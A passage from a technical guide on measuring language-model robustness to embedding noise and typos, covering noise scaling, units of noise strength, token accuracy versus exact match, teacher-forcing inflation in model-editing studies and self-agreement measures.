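As with typos, the instructions, answer options and special tokens should stay unperturbed, so the evaluator sets $m_i$ to 0 for them and to 1 for the customer's message. The evaluator should reuse the same noise draws at each strength and increase only $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$, the answers should match those of an ordinary run.

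A few models multiply their embeddings by a large constant before the first layer. The same noise is much weaker relative to the embeddings when added after this multiplication than before it, so evaluators have to state where they added the noise.

### Noise on the answer tokens

Evaluators usually measure token accuracy with teacher forcing, which means the model receives the question and the reference answer together and predicts each answer token from the question and the correct earlier answer tokens. Noise added to the whole sequence also perturbs the answer. If the reference answer is "faulty lamp switch", the model predicts "faulty" from a noisy question alone, but "switch" from a noisy question and noisy copies of "faulty" and "lamp". Long answers therefore tend to lose more accuracy than short ones, and the curve no longer measures only the model's robustness to noise in the question.

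In free generation, the model writes the answer from its own earlier tokens, so the answer does not exist yet when the program perturbs the prompt. Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, add noise to the prompt's embeddings once and look up the embedding of each generated token without noise. This is the right design for simulating a damaged input, because a customer's errors affect only the customer's message. A program that adds noise inside the lookup step will also perturb each token the model writes, and the evaluator may not notice.

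### The NEFTune rule

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning, with the aim of improving a model's answers rather than its robustness. Their scaling rule also works as a way of setting noise at test time. It draws each entry of $\varepsilon$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the input's length:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\varepsilon_i$$

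The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find how much noise each token gets, note that a uniform draw between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3. The squares of $d$ such draws add up to about $d/3$, so the noise on one token has a norm of about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{3}} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{3L}}$$

The norm of the noise on each token doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, but it falls as the length $L$ grows. With $\alpha = 5$, it is 0.29 in an input of 100 tokens and 0.09 in one of 1,000. Over the whole sequence, the noise has a norm of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.9, at any length.

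Jain and colleagues took this scaling from work on adversarial training. Limiting the total perturbation makes sense there, because an attacker can concentrate all of it on one token. Random noise is spread across every token, so at a fixed $\alpha$ each token in a longer input receives less of it. A robustness curve plotted against $\alpha$ therefore makes long inputs look more robust than they are. To give a 1,000-token input the same noise per token that a 100-token input gets at $\alpha = 5$, the evaluator would have to raise $\alpha$ to about 16.

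$L$ is also easy to get wrong. Programs often pad short inputs with filler tokens so that every input in a batch has the same length. If $L$ includes the filler, a 100-token message padded to 1,000 tokens gets less than a third of the intended noise per token. Jain and colleagues avoid this by computing the factor separately for each sequence when lengths differ. Similarly, if $L$ includes the answer, a 300-token answer to a 100-token question raises $L$ to 400 and halves the noise on the question.

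Free generation can cause the opposite error. Most programs save their earlier computations and feed in only the newest token at each step. A program that applies the rule inside the lookup step then uses $L = 1$, so each generated token gets noise with a norm of 2.9, ten times the noise on each token of a 100-token prompt.

The same $\alpha$ doesn't always mean the same amount of noise. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (Christophe, Raha and colleagues, 2024) applied NEFTune to medical models but printed the scaling factor as $\sqrt{\alpha/(Ld)}$, with $\alpha$ inside the root. At $\alpha = 5$ and 100 tokens, that formula gives a noise norm per token of 0.13 instead of 0.29. This is probably a misprint, because the paper cites Jain and colleagues for the method and mentions no change to the rule. If the experiments did use the formula as printed, $\alpha = 5$ there corresponds to about 2.2 in the original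 formula. Reporting the noise norm alongside $\alpha$ would remove the ambiguity.

### Three units of strength

An evaluator can state the strength of embedding noise as an absolute standard deviation, relative to the general scale of the model's embeddings, or relative to the norm of each vector the noise is added to. The choice can change which model looks more robust.

Two invented models, A and B, both have $d = 4{,}096$. The entries of their embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.02 in model A and 0.1 in model B, so a typical vector has a norm of about 1.3 in A and 6.4 in B. The table gives the noise norm as a share of the vector's norm for a typical token in each model and for a token in model A whose vector is half the usual length.

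| Setting | Typical token, model A | Typical token, model B | Short vector, model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.01 | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1 times the embeddings' standard deviation | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.1 times each vector's norm | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the noise had the same absolute standard deviation for both models, model B would probably look more robust simply because its embedding values are larger. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) describes a related effect deeper inside real models, where equal noise on the input embeddings moved the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-7B much less than those of Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's internal vectors have far larger norms, and both models rescale these vectors to a standard size before using them. Rescaling shrinks a fixed disturbance more when the vector is longer, and Okutomi's hypothesis that this explains the difference is plausible.

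If fine-tuning changed the embedding table, a noise-tuned model and its clean-tuned control can differ in embedding size. A model with larger embeddings would withstand noise of a fixed absolute size better, but this wouldn't help it with typos. Comparing the average embedding norm in the two models takes a minute and shows whether one has larger embeddings.

Wong and colleagues computed the standard deviation of all the entries in GPT-2's embedding table, 0.144, and set the noise to between 0.05 and 0.4 times that value. This corrects for differences in embedding scale between models but not between tokens.

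Scaling the noise to each vector's norm corrects for both. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard deviation of each noise entry to $\sigma\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, where $z$ is the vector receiving the noise and $d$ is its dimension. The norm of the noise is then about $\sigma$ times the norm of the vector, so at $\sigma = 1$ the noise is about as long as the vector.

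Papers sometimes mix units for noise strength. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) describes $\sigma$ as a ratio of norms when reporting its noise scan, but uses it as an absolute standard deviation in the equation that defines its method. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, $\sigma = 0.2$ means noise with a norm of 12.8 in the equation, but a norm one fifth of the vector's in the scan. The two agree only if the vector's norm is 64.

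The ratio of norms is the best default for the horizontal axis. Reporting the absolute standard deviation beside it lets others repeat the test. Uniform and Gaussian noise usually have similar effects when their standard deviations match, because each layer sums contributions from many entries. To match them, the evaluator has to convert the uniform range to a standard deviation, which is 0.58 for a draw between −1 and 1.

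### What recent scans found

Wong and colleagues perturbed the prompt embeddings of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to make repeated runs differ without spoiling the output. On three multiple-choice tasks, each with 100 questions and three sets of draws, the largest drop in score was only 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, rose by at most 1.3%.

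This result is weak evidence of how robust GPT-2 is. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely of four endings to a passage, its clean score was 25%, no better than guessing. The scan also stopped too early. Scores were still flat at the strongest noise, which had a norm of about 1.6 per token, roughly 40% of the norm of a typical GPT-2 embedding. The scan can therefore only set a lower limit on the noise strength the model tolerates.

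Jerge and Evans tested much stronger noise, up to 50 times as long as the vector it was added to. They added it to hidden states rather than to the embeddings of a prompt. A hidden state is the vector a model has computed for a token at one of its layers, and their method feeds it back in as the next input in place of a word. In the five open models they tested, accuracy held up at first as the noise grew, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance. An S-shaped curve fitted each model's results with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94.

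An S-shaped curve will closely fit almost any score that starts high and ends at its floor, so a good fit is not very informative. Robustness depends on the noise strength at which the score drops most steeply, and this can differ tenfold between two models with equally good fits.

The scan by Wang and colleagues shows how differently two models can respond to noise. They used versions of GPT-2 and of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that work through mathematics problems in six steps. At each step, the model passes a vector to itself instead of writing words, and the researchers added noise to those vectors. The table gives accuracy on 300 problems.

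| Noise norm divided by vector norm | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, noise from the start (%) | 42.3 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 30.0 | 18.1 | – | – |
| GPT-2, noise from step 3 (%) | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 32.1 | – | – |
| Llama (%) | 54.3 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 43.8 | 32.6 |

At a ratio of 2, GPT-2 lost 24 points with noise from the start and 10 with noise from step 3, while Llama lost 2. The comparison isn't exact, because the Llama figures appear to average over different starting steps. But even GPT-2's smaller loss is five times Llama's, so models can evidently lose different amounts at the same ratio.

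Llama kept 60% of its clean score at a ratio of 8, which seems surprising because the noisy vector is then almost pure noise. Random noise in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so even at a ratio of 2 the noisy vector points about 63 degrees away from the original. Llama may tolerate noise well, or it may get much of its accuracy without these vectors. Replacing them with random numbers would help distinguish the two explanations, and a test on prompt embeddings should include the same control. If accuracy stays high when the message's embeddings are pure noise, the model is answering from something else in the prompt.

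Wang and colleagues needed noise that changed some outcomes without ruining the model, so they considered only settings that lowered the score by less than five points. For GPT-2 they chose a ratio of 1.5 starting at step 3, which lowered the score by 4.94 points. That is too close to the limit to distinguish from chance. Applying the same ratio from the start would have lowered the score by 12 points. For Llama they chose a ratio of 2. Jerge and Evans picked a ratio of 0.2 because accuracy there stayed within 2–5% of the clean score. This is a sensible way to set the noise for a method that needs some, but it can't support a claim of robustness, because both groups chose a strength that did little harm.

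Okutomi measured stability rather than accuracy, dividing the distance a hidden state moved by the size of the noise that moved it. With 40 sets of draws per question and an absolute standard deviation of 0.01, confidently wrong answers were about as stable as confidently right ones, with average differences between 0.4% and 6.1% across three models. Because a result at one noise strength may not hold at others, Okutomi repeated the comparison at eight levels from 0.0025 to 0.05, on two of the models and four of the eleven topics, and the difference stayed small throughout. This suggests that stable hidden states should not be treated as a sign of correct answers.

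For a new model, a sensible first scan uses widely spaced ratios, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, on examples set aside for this purpose. The evaluator can then add levels where the score falls and keep the test set for the final curve. The scans above give no reason to expect scores to fall at the same ratio in different models.

### Random noise and directed noise

These models withstood noise with the same norm as the embeddings, even though tiny adversarial changes can make a model fail. The explanation is mostly geometric. Let $D$ be the distance between a token's embedding and a neighboring token's, and suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate. The noisy vector ends up closer to the neighbor if the noise moves it more than $D/2$ in the neighbor's direction.

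Only the part of the noise that points toward the neighbor counts. However many dimensions there are, that part is a single normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it has to exceed $D/2$. The probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. With $d = 4{,}096$, $D = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise norm is about 6.4, more than six times the distance to the neighbor. Yet the probability of passing the midpoint is $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million. A step aimed straight at the neighbor reaches the midpoint with a norm of only 0.5.

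Random noise is spread over all the dimensions, so in any one direction it moves the vector by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the noise's norm, which is 1/64 at this size. An attacker can point a perturbation of the same norm entirely in the direction that does harm. FreeLB, an earlier training method that Jain and colleagues contrast with their own, does something close to this. It starts from a small random perturbation and then uses the gradient to find the perturbation that affects performance most. The gradient shows how the model's error changes with each number in the embeddings.

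In a real vocabulary, each token has many possible neighbors. If 100,000 tokens all lay at distance 1 from a given token, the chance that noise would move its vector closer to at least one of them would be at most 3% at $\sigma = 0.1$. At $\sigma = 0.15$, the noisy vector would on average be closer to 43 of them than to its own token. Noise can therefore go from harmless to overwhelming over a small range of strengths, which is another reason to space the levels of a scan closely around the decline.

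This calculation compares random and directed noise but doesn't model the network. A language model processes each noisy vector as it is, without rounding it to the nearest token, so the answer may change well before the vector reaches a midpoint between tokens or stay the same well beyond it. Small errors at many positions can also combine in ways that the distance for a single token doesn't capture. Still, a flat curve under Gaussian noise doesn't rule out complete failure under a much smaller directed change.

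### From embedding noise to typos

The company with the customer messages wants to know whether a model that withstands embedding noise will also withstand misspellings. It may not, because typing errors make large changes at a few positions, while Gaussian noise makes small changes at all of them. Swapping one token in a 100-token message for a neighbor at distance 1 shifts the grid of embeddings by 1 in total. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ shifts it by 64, yet may well do less harm. Typos can also change the number of tokens, which embedding noise never does.

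Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the same fine-tuned models on both kinds of noise, using eight standard English-language tasks. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several methods that penalize a model during training if small changes in its embeddings have large effects. Their own method, JacHess, applies the penalty at every layer, while the older Cross-Hölder method applies it only at the output.

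JacHess made models more accurate under embedding noise. It also raised accuracy by between 2.0 and 9.1 points in all 15 combinations of five models and three rates of token corruption (10%, 15% and 20%). This fits the idea that models that withstand embedding noise better also withstand token corruption better. But JacHess also raised accuracy on clean inputs. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, up to 2.7 points of its 4.3-point lead at 20% corruption were already present on clean text.

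Cross-Hölder fits the idea less well. Jukić and Šnajder found no significant gain from it under embedding noise, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 14 of the 15 token-corruption tests, by up to 3.5 points. An evaluator who screened the methods with embedding noise alone would have dismissed Cross-Hölder, even though it helped a little with corrupted tokens, which are themselves only a stand-in for typos.

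In a smaller and more recent comparison, Okutomi found that embedding noise moved the hidden states of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model more than those of Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning also moved DeepSeek's hidden states more. On confidently correct items, they moved by 0.29 of their norm, compared with 0.20 for Qwen. Both perturbations therefore rank the models in the same order, but with only two models this would happen half the time by chance. The comparison also uses rewording rather than misspelt text, and hidden-state movement rather than accuracy.

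A direct test would check whether embedding noise and recorded typos rank a set of fine-tuned models with similar clean accuracy in the same order. For each model, the evaluator would find the norm ratio at which embedding noise lowers accuracy by five points, then measure the loss from typos at their natural frequency. This requires more models than most studies include. With five models, only a perfect match between the rankings would be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten, a rank correlation of about 0.65 would be enough. For a company with two candidate models and a folder of real customer messages, it is easier to test the typos directly.

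## Scoring the answers: token accuracy and its alternatives

The evaluator has to turn the model's answers into one score for each perturbation strength. This is easy if every answer is a single token, such as a category label, because the token is either right or wrong. With longer answers, the evaluator has to decide how much credit a partly correct answer earns and whether the model sees any of the correct answer during the test. Depending on these choices, the same model's score can fall gradually or sharply as the perturbations get stronger.

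### Token accuracy

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the tokens of the reference answer. Write $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$, and $p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at that position. Token accuracy is

$$\text{TokAcc}(x, y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model's top-ranked token is correct and 0 otherwise. The score is teacher-forced, because $y_{<t}$ comes from the reference. It takes little compute, because one pass through the model covers every position, while free generation requires a pass for each token.

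The formula counts only answer tokens, but a program may also count the prompt, the template around it and the end marker, a special token the model outputs to stop writing. For example, a model might correctly predict 24 of 60 prompt tokens, all 10 template tokens, 2 of 3 answer tokens and the one end marker.

| Tokens counted | Correct | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Answer and end marker | 3 of 4 | 75% |
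| Answer, end marker and template | 13 of 14 | 93% |
| Everything | 37 of 74 | 50% |

Including the message in the score is especially misleading in a noise test, because no model can predict random typos. If typos turn the message into 80 tokens and the model predicts 20 of them, the combined score for message and answer falls from 50% to 35%, even though the answer is as good as before.

Fine-tuning programs often let the user leave the prompt out of the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) did with the TRL library. A token accuracy reported during training may still include the prompt. The evaluator can check by scoring one short example and counting the positions by hand.

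The method of averaging matters just as much. If a model gets 5 of 10 tokens right in one answer and 190 of 190 in another, pooling all the tokens gives 195/200, or 97.5%, while averaging the two answers' scores gives 75%. If both answers were perfect on clean text and noise caused the five errors, accuracy falls by 2.5 points under pooling and 25 points under averaging by answer. Pooling gives more weight to long answers, which often contain many easy tokens. Averaging within each batch and then across batches gives a third number, which depends on which answers share a batch.

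*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* avoids this problem by scoring the first five tokens of every answer. It also computes the score at every layer of the model, by passing the vector from that layer through the model's final output step to see which token it would rank first:

$$\text{TokAcc}_\ell = \frac{1}{5n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{v}\, p_\ell(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) = y_{i,t}\Big]$$

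Here $n$ is the number of test examples, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the prompt and reference answer of example $i$, and $p_\ell$ is the distribution read off at layer $\ell$. At the last layer, the score is ordinary token accuracy over the first five tokens of each answer. If every answer contributes five tokens, pooling tokens across answers gives the same result as averaging the accuracy of each answer. But some answers are shorter, and the paper's example, "1889", may well be one of them.

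The paper applied this measure to question answering and translation with versions of GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 fine-tuned on noisy data. The test inputs were clean, so the results show how noisy training affects clean performance at each layer, not how performance changes as inputs become more perturbed. The formula describes teacher forcing, but the results caption refers to "generated" tokens, which would normally mean free generation. The score for a five-token answer can depend on which method was used.

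### What the correct prefix gives away

A model that is given the start of the correct answer can often predict the rest without the prompt. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Once the model has received "Massachusetts", it is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

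Suppose an answer has eight tokens and only the first depends on the prompt. If noise makes the prompt unreadable, the model gets the first token wrong, but it is then given the correct one and predicts the other seven correctly. Its token accuracy is 87.5%, and stronger noise can't lower it further. When generating an answer in actual use, the model would have continued from its own wrong first token.

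*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how much accuracy can differ between the two situations. The researchers gave models a randomly ordered list of the links in a network where several separate paths lead out from a central point. The prompt also named a goal at the end of one path, and the answer was the sequence of points leading to it. The models learned up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but when generating freely on new networks of the same shape, they found the right path only about as often as random guessing would. When given a randomly chosen first step, they followed the path it began with nearly 100% accuracy on most networks.

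With five paths of four points each, such a model gets the first point right 20% of the time and the other three almost always. Its token accuracy would be about $(0.2 + 3)/4$, or 80%, while only 20% of its complete answers would be right. Erasing the goal from the prompt would make the task impossible, but it should hardly change either figure, because the model already guesses the first point. Damaging the list of links would lower token accuracy, because the model needs the list to follow a path. Token accuracy therefore reflects noise in the links but not noise in the goal, which determines the correct answer.

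### Finding the floor

To find how much of the score doesn't depend on the message, the evaluator can score the same reference answers with the message removed or replaced by another test message, leaving the instructions and template unchanged. A replacement is usually the better control, because an empty message is an unusual input and the model may react to it oddly. The evaluator should draw replacements at random, including any that happen to have the same correct answer, since a model that ignores the message would also be right some of the time.

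If a model's token accuracy is 95% on clean messages, 90% at some noise strength and 85% with swapped messages, its retention at that strength is 95%, which looks excellent. But the message was contributing only ten points in the first place, and the noise has removed five of them. Writing $A_0$ for the clean score, $A_s$ for the score at strength $s$ and $F$ for the floor, the share of the message's contribution that survives is

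$$\frac{A_s - F}{A_0 - F} = \frac{90 - 85}{95 - 85} = 50\%$$

When the clean score is only a point or two above the floor, this ratio mostly reflects chance, so the evaluator should use a different score.

Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the floor can be most of the score. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and had another model judge whether its answers agreed with the references. Token accuracy was 40.6% when the answers agreed and only three points lower, at 37.6%, when they didn't and the model apparently didn't know the fact. The floor would probably be somewhat lower with the questions removed from the prompt, because a question indicates what kind of answer is expected.

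A simpler safeguard is to report accuracy separately for each token position. The first answer token has no correct prefix to help it, so in the eight-token example all the damage would show up there. This works less well when answers begin with an uninformative word such as "the".

### From token accuracy to exact match

In free generation, the usual strict score is exact match. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its top-ranked token, the evaluator can calculate exact match from the teacher-forced run as the share of answers in which every token is right, including the end marker. This works because the model reproduces the reference only if it ranks every token first after the correct earlier ones, which is what teacher forcing checks. Comparing the texts is slightly more lenient, because the model can occasionally write the same text with different tokens. *KLOD* (2026),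 which proposes a method for changing facts stored in a model, describes a strict score of this kind alongside token accuracy.

If each of $L$ tokens is right with probability $a$, independently of the others, the probability of an exact match is $a^L$. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this falls quickly as $L$ grows. With an error rate of only 1% per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical model that writes 50-token answers.

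| Characters replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy (%) | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| Exact match (%) | 90 | 78 | 61 | 36 | 8 |

At the strongest noise, the model retains 95% of its token accuracy on clean inputs but less than a tenth of its exact match, even though both rows score the same predictions. The two rows would be identical if every answer were one token long.

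Real errors aren't independent, so exact match can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. It is higher when errors cluster in certain answers. Suppose half the answers have every token right and the other half have a token accuracy of 96%. The average is still 98%, but exact match is $(1 + 0.96^{50})/2$, or 56%, instead of 36%. Noise tends to cluster errors this way because it garbles some inputs much more than others.

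Exact match is lower than the formula predicts when errors cluster at certain positions. In the example where only the first of eight tokens depends on the prompt, token accuracy is 87.5% and the formula gives an exact match of 34%, but the actual exact match is zero. The same happens in the network task, where about 20% of the paths are right but the formula gives $0.8^4$, or 41%.

The same token accuracy is compatible with a very wide range of exact-match scores. A hundred answers of 50 tokens at 98% token accuracy contain 100 errors. If each answer contains one error, exact match is zero, and if two answers contain all the errors, it is 98%. The evaluator can count the perfect answers directly, so there is no reason to estimate exact match from token accuracy.

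Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered ZsRE questions, only 0.5% of the answers that a judge marked correct matched the reference exactly. A score that starts so close to zero can't show damage from noise. To avoid this, the evaluator can specify the answer format in the instructions, accept a list of alternative answers, or have another language model judge whether the answer is right. The judge should see the clean question, because otherwise the score will also depend on how well the judge handles typos.

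### Sudden drops and the choice of score

Researchers have debated a similar effect in studies of model size. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly once language models grew large enough, but Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of score produced this pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of token edits needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Accuracy had jumped with model size, but the new score improved smoothly as models grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between exact match and the probability the model assigns to individual tokens.

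The reply to this argument is that a score can be smooth because it measures something else. According to the survey, token edit distance may not suit arithmetic, because it credits answers that look similar to the right one even though a product with one wrong digit is still wrong. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task the distance hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated only weakly with exact match. Partial credit doesn't always remove the jumps either. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), they remained on three text-generation tasks under BLEU and two other partial-credit scores.

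Scores based on probabilities can also change when the model has become no better or worse at the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on every option scores 0.75, half the first model's score, although neither model uses the question. In a noise test, a model that noise has already made useless could therefore seem to recover as the noise gets stronger, simply because it becomes less confident.

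This debate concerns model size, but the same arithmetic applies to noise. Exact match can fall steeply at some noise strength even if the model itself doesn't change abruptly there, and answers can become unusable while token accuracy declines only gently. Exact match is the relevant measure for a customer who needs the whole answer to be right.

### The case of model editing

Research on model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model without retraining it, shows how much the scoring method can inflate results. Researchers usually check an edit by asking the model about the new fact and computing token accuracy under teacher forcing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a more realistic test, in which the model wrote its own answer and another language model judged it. The table gives the paper's results for six editing methods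 applied to Llama-2-7b-chat, on questions the model had answered wrongly before the edit.

| Editing method | Teacher-forced token accuracy (%) | Free generation, judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |

Across the study's three models, the average on these questions fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. WISE and GRACE ranked second and third under teacher forcing but last in free generation.

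The realistic test added instructions to the question, let the model generate freely, let it decide when to stop, and replaced token matching with a judge, so teacher forcing isn't the only cause of the inflated scores. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the inflation to teacher forcing and to cutting the output off at the length of the reference answer. Models edited with WISE and GRACE mainly failed by giving the right answer and then adding wrong information, which the cut-off removed from the score. If the end marker counted, a model that failed to stop would lose one token under teacher forcing but would fail an exact-match test.

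With everything else unchanged, the added instructions lowered GRACE's token accuracy on Llama-3-8B from 99.8% to 41.2%, while four other methods lost between five and seven points. Changing the wording around a question is a perturbation, so token accuracy can detect some failures of robustness even with teacher forcing.

*KLOD*, from August 2026, still scores its edits by token accuracy under teacher forcing, following the EasyEdit library's protocol. Teacher forcing can also inflate the scores of tools that read a model's internal vectors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a detector that predicts from these vectors whether an answer is right. On multiple-choice questions, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the answers, but only 69% of the time when Qwen2-7B generated them. Guessing would give 50%.

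### Agreement with the clean output

Measures of stability, or self-agreement, need no reference answers, because they compare the perturbed output with the model's own clean output. The simplest is top-1 match, the share of inputs for which the model's top-ranked next token stays the same. A finer one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full probability distributions. With $P$ for the clean distribution, $Q$ for the noisy one and $M$ for their average, it is

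$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for distributions with no tokens in common. Tao and colleagues plot retained agreement as one minus this divergence, so their curves can't fall below 0.31. A reader who reads these values as percentages would think a model had kept almost a third of its performance when its output had changed completely.

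The two measures can conflict. Suppose only two tokens are possible and noise changes their probabilities from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%. The top token changes, but the divergence is only 0.02. If the probabilities instead go from 98% and 2% to 55% and 45%, the top token stays the same, but the divergence is 0.15. Tao and colleagues therefore warn that predicting a model's divergence curve does not guarantee anything about its top-1 accuracy.

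Neither measure shows whether the output is right. Liu and colleagues compared an edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the original on questions unrelated to the edits. With the weakest protection against side effects, the two models ranked the same next token first on only 29% of the questions. Yet token accuracy on these questions rose from 38.5% to 42.9%, possibly because editing had made the model answer in the dataset's short format. Token accuracy alone would not have revealed this large change in behavior. Self-agreement alone can be just as misleading, because it can rise while accuracy collapses.

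Cross-tabulating correctness on clean and perturbed inputs shows how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right. The invented company's noise-tuned model sorted 430 of 500 messages correctly when they were clean and 360 when 20% of the characters were wrong. The results might break down as follows.

| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
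| Right when clean | 345 | 85 | 430 |
| Wrong when clean | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 360 | 140 | 500 |

Noise broke 85 correct answers and corrected 15 wrong ones, mostly by luck, so the accuracy curve shows a net loss of 70. Retention is still 84%, but only 345 of the 430 originally correct answers, or 80%, stayed correct. If 40 of the 55 messages that were wrong both times got the same wrong label twice, self-agreement is $(345 + 40)/500$, or 77%. This measure counts those 40 messages as stable, even though the company would want them all fixed.

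A second model could have the same totals with 130 answers broken and 60 corrected. Its accuracy curve would be identical at these two points, but its answers would depend much more on incidental spelling changes. The table shows this difference, and the evaluator can produce it without running the model again.

### Choosing a score for the claim

Testing a claim that customers will still get correct answers requires scoring the model's freely generated answers, because those are what customers will see. Exact match is enough for short answers in a fixed format, but open answers require a judge or a list of accepted answers. If the model writes out its reasoning first, only the conclusion should count, because exact match on the reasoning would fail a model that reached the right result through different steps. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) defines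 end-to-end error this way. The model generates every step from its own earlier output, and only the final token is checked.

Token accuracy suits a narrower claim, that the model can still predict the reference answer from a damaged prompt. It is useful when the model is too weak to produce many complete answers, or when repeating free generation at every perturbation strength would take too much compute. The evaluator has to report which tokens count, how they are averaged and what the floor is. To support a claim of stability, for example that typos rarely change which department receives a message, the evaluator needs top-1 match for one-token labels or agreement between complete outputs for longer ones. Jensen–Shannon divergence is better for systems that use the probabilities themselves, such as one that sends uncertain cases to a person.

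Reporting two scores helps because each can prevent a misreading of the other. If exact match collapses while accuracy on the first tokens stays well above its floor, the model is probably still interpreting the prompt correctly and making small errors late in the answer, which a spelling check or a looser format might repair. If both fall to the floor, the model can no longer interpret the prompt. A single summary of one score's curve, such as the area under it, can't distinguish these cases because it omits whatever the score omits. An evaluator who can report only one score should choose correctness in free generation, since users don't give the model the first half of the right answer.

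## Checking accuracy on held-out, unperturbed inputs

Tao and colleagues tried to make trained language models more robust by fine-tuning their last four layers on text with character noise. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. At the first rate they tried, $10^{-5}$, the models scored better on the noise measure, but their accuracy on downstream tasks fell to nearly zero. A rate ten times smaller preserved clean accuracy but improved robustness by only five to eight points on a sentiment task. An evaluator who looked only at the noise measure would have chosen the models trained at the higher rate.

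The paper's noise measures for language models are measures of self-agreement, which can improve simply because the output depends less on the input. Suppose fine-tuning turns the model's next-token probabilities into a blend, in which a share $\lambda$ comes from a fixed distribution $R$ that is the same for every input, and the rest comes from the original model. If $P$ and $Q$ are the original model's distributions on clean and noisy text, the convexity of the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives

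$$\text{JS}\big((1-\lambda)P+\lambda R,\ (1-\lambda)Q+\lambda R\big) \le (1-\lambda)\,\text{JS}(P,Q)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a divergence of 0.30 drops to 0.15 or less, although the model has learned nothing about typos. With $\lambda = 1$, the divergence is zero because the model's output does not depend on the question.

Tao and colleagues attribute the collapse to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning. They don't describe the models' outputs, so a shift toward fixed outputs is only a plausible explanation. A model that always answers "positive" still gets about half the items right on a balanced two-way sentiment task. If the downstream tasks were of this kind, accuracy near zero suggests that the models had stopped producing valid labels. Scoring the models on clean, held-out examples reveals either failure and requires only one more test run.

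### Splitting the data before perturbing it

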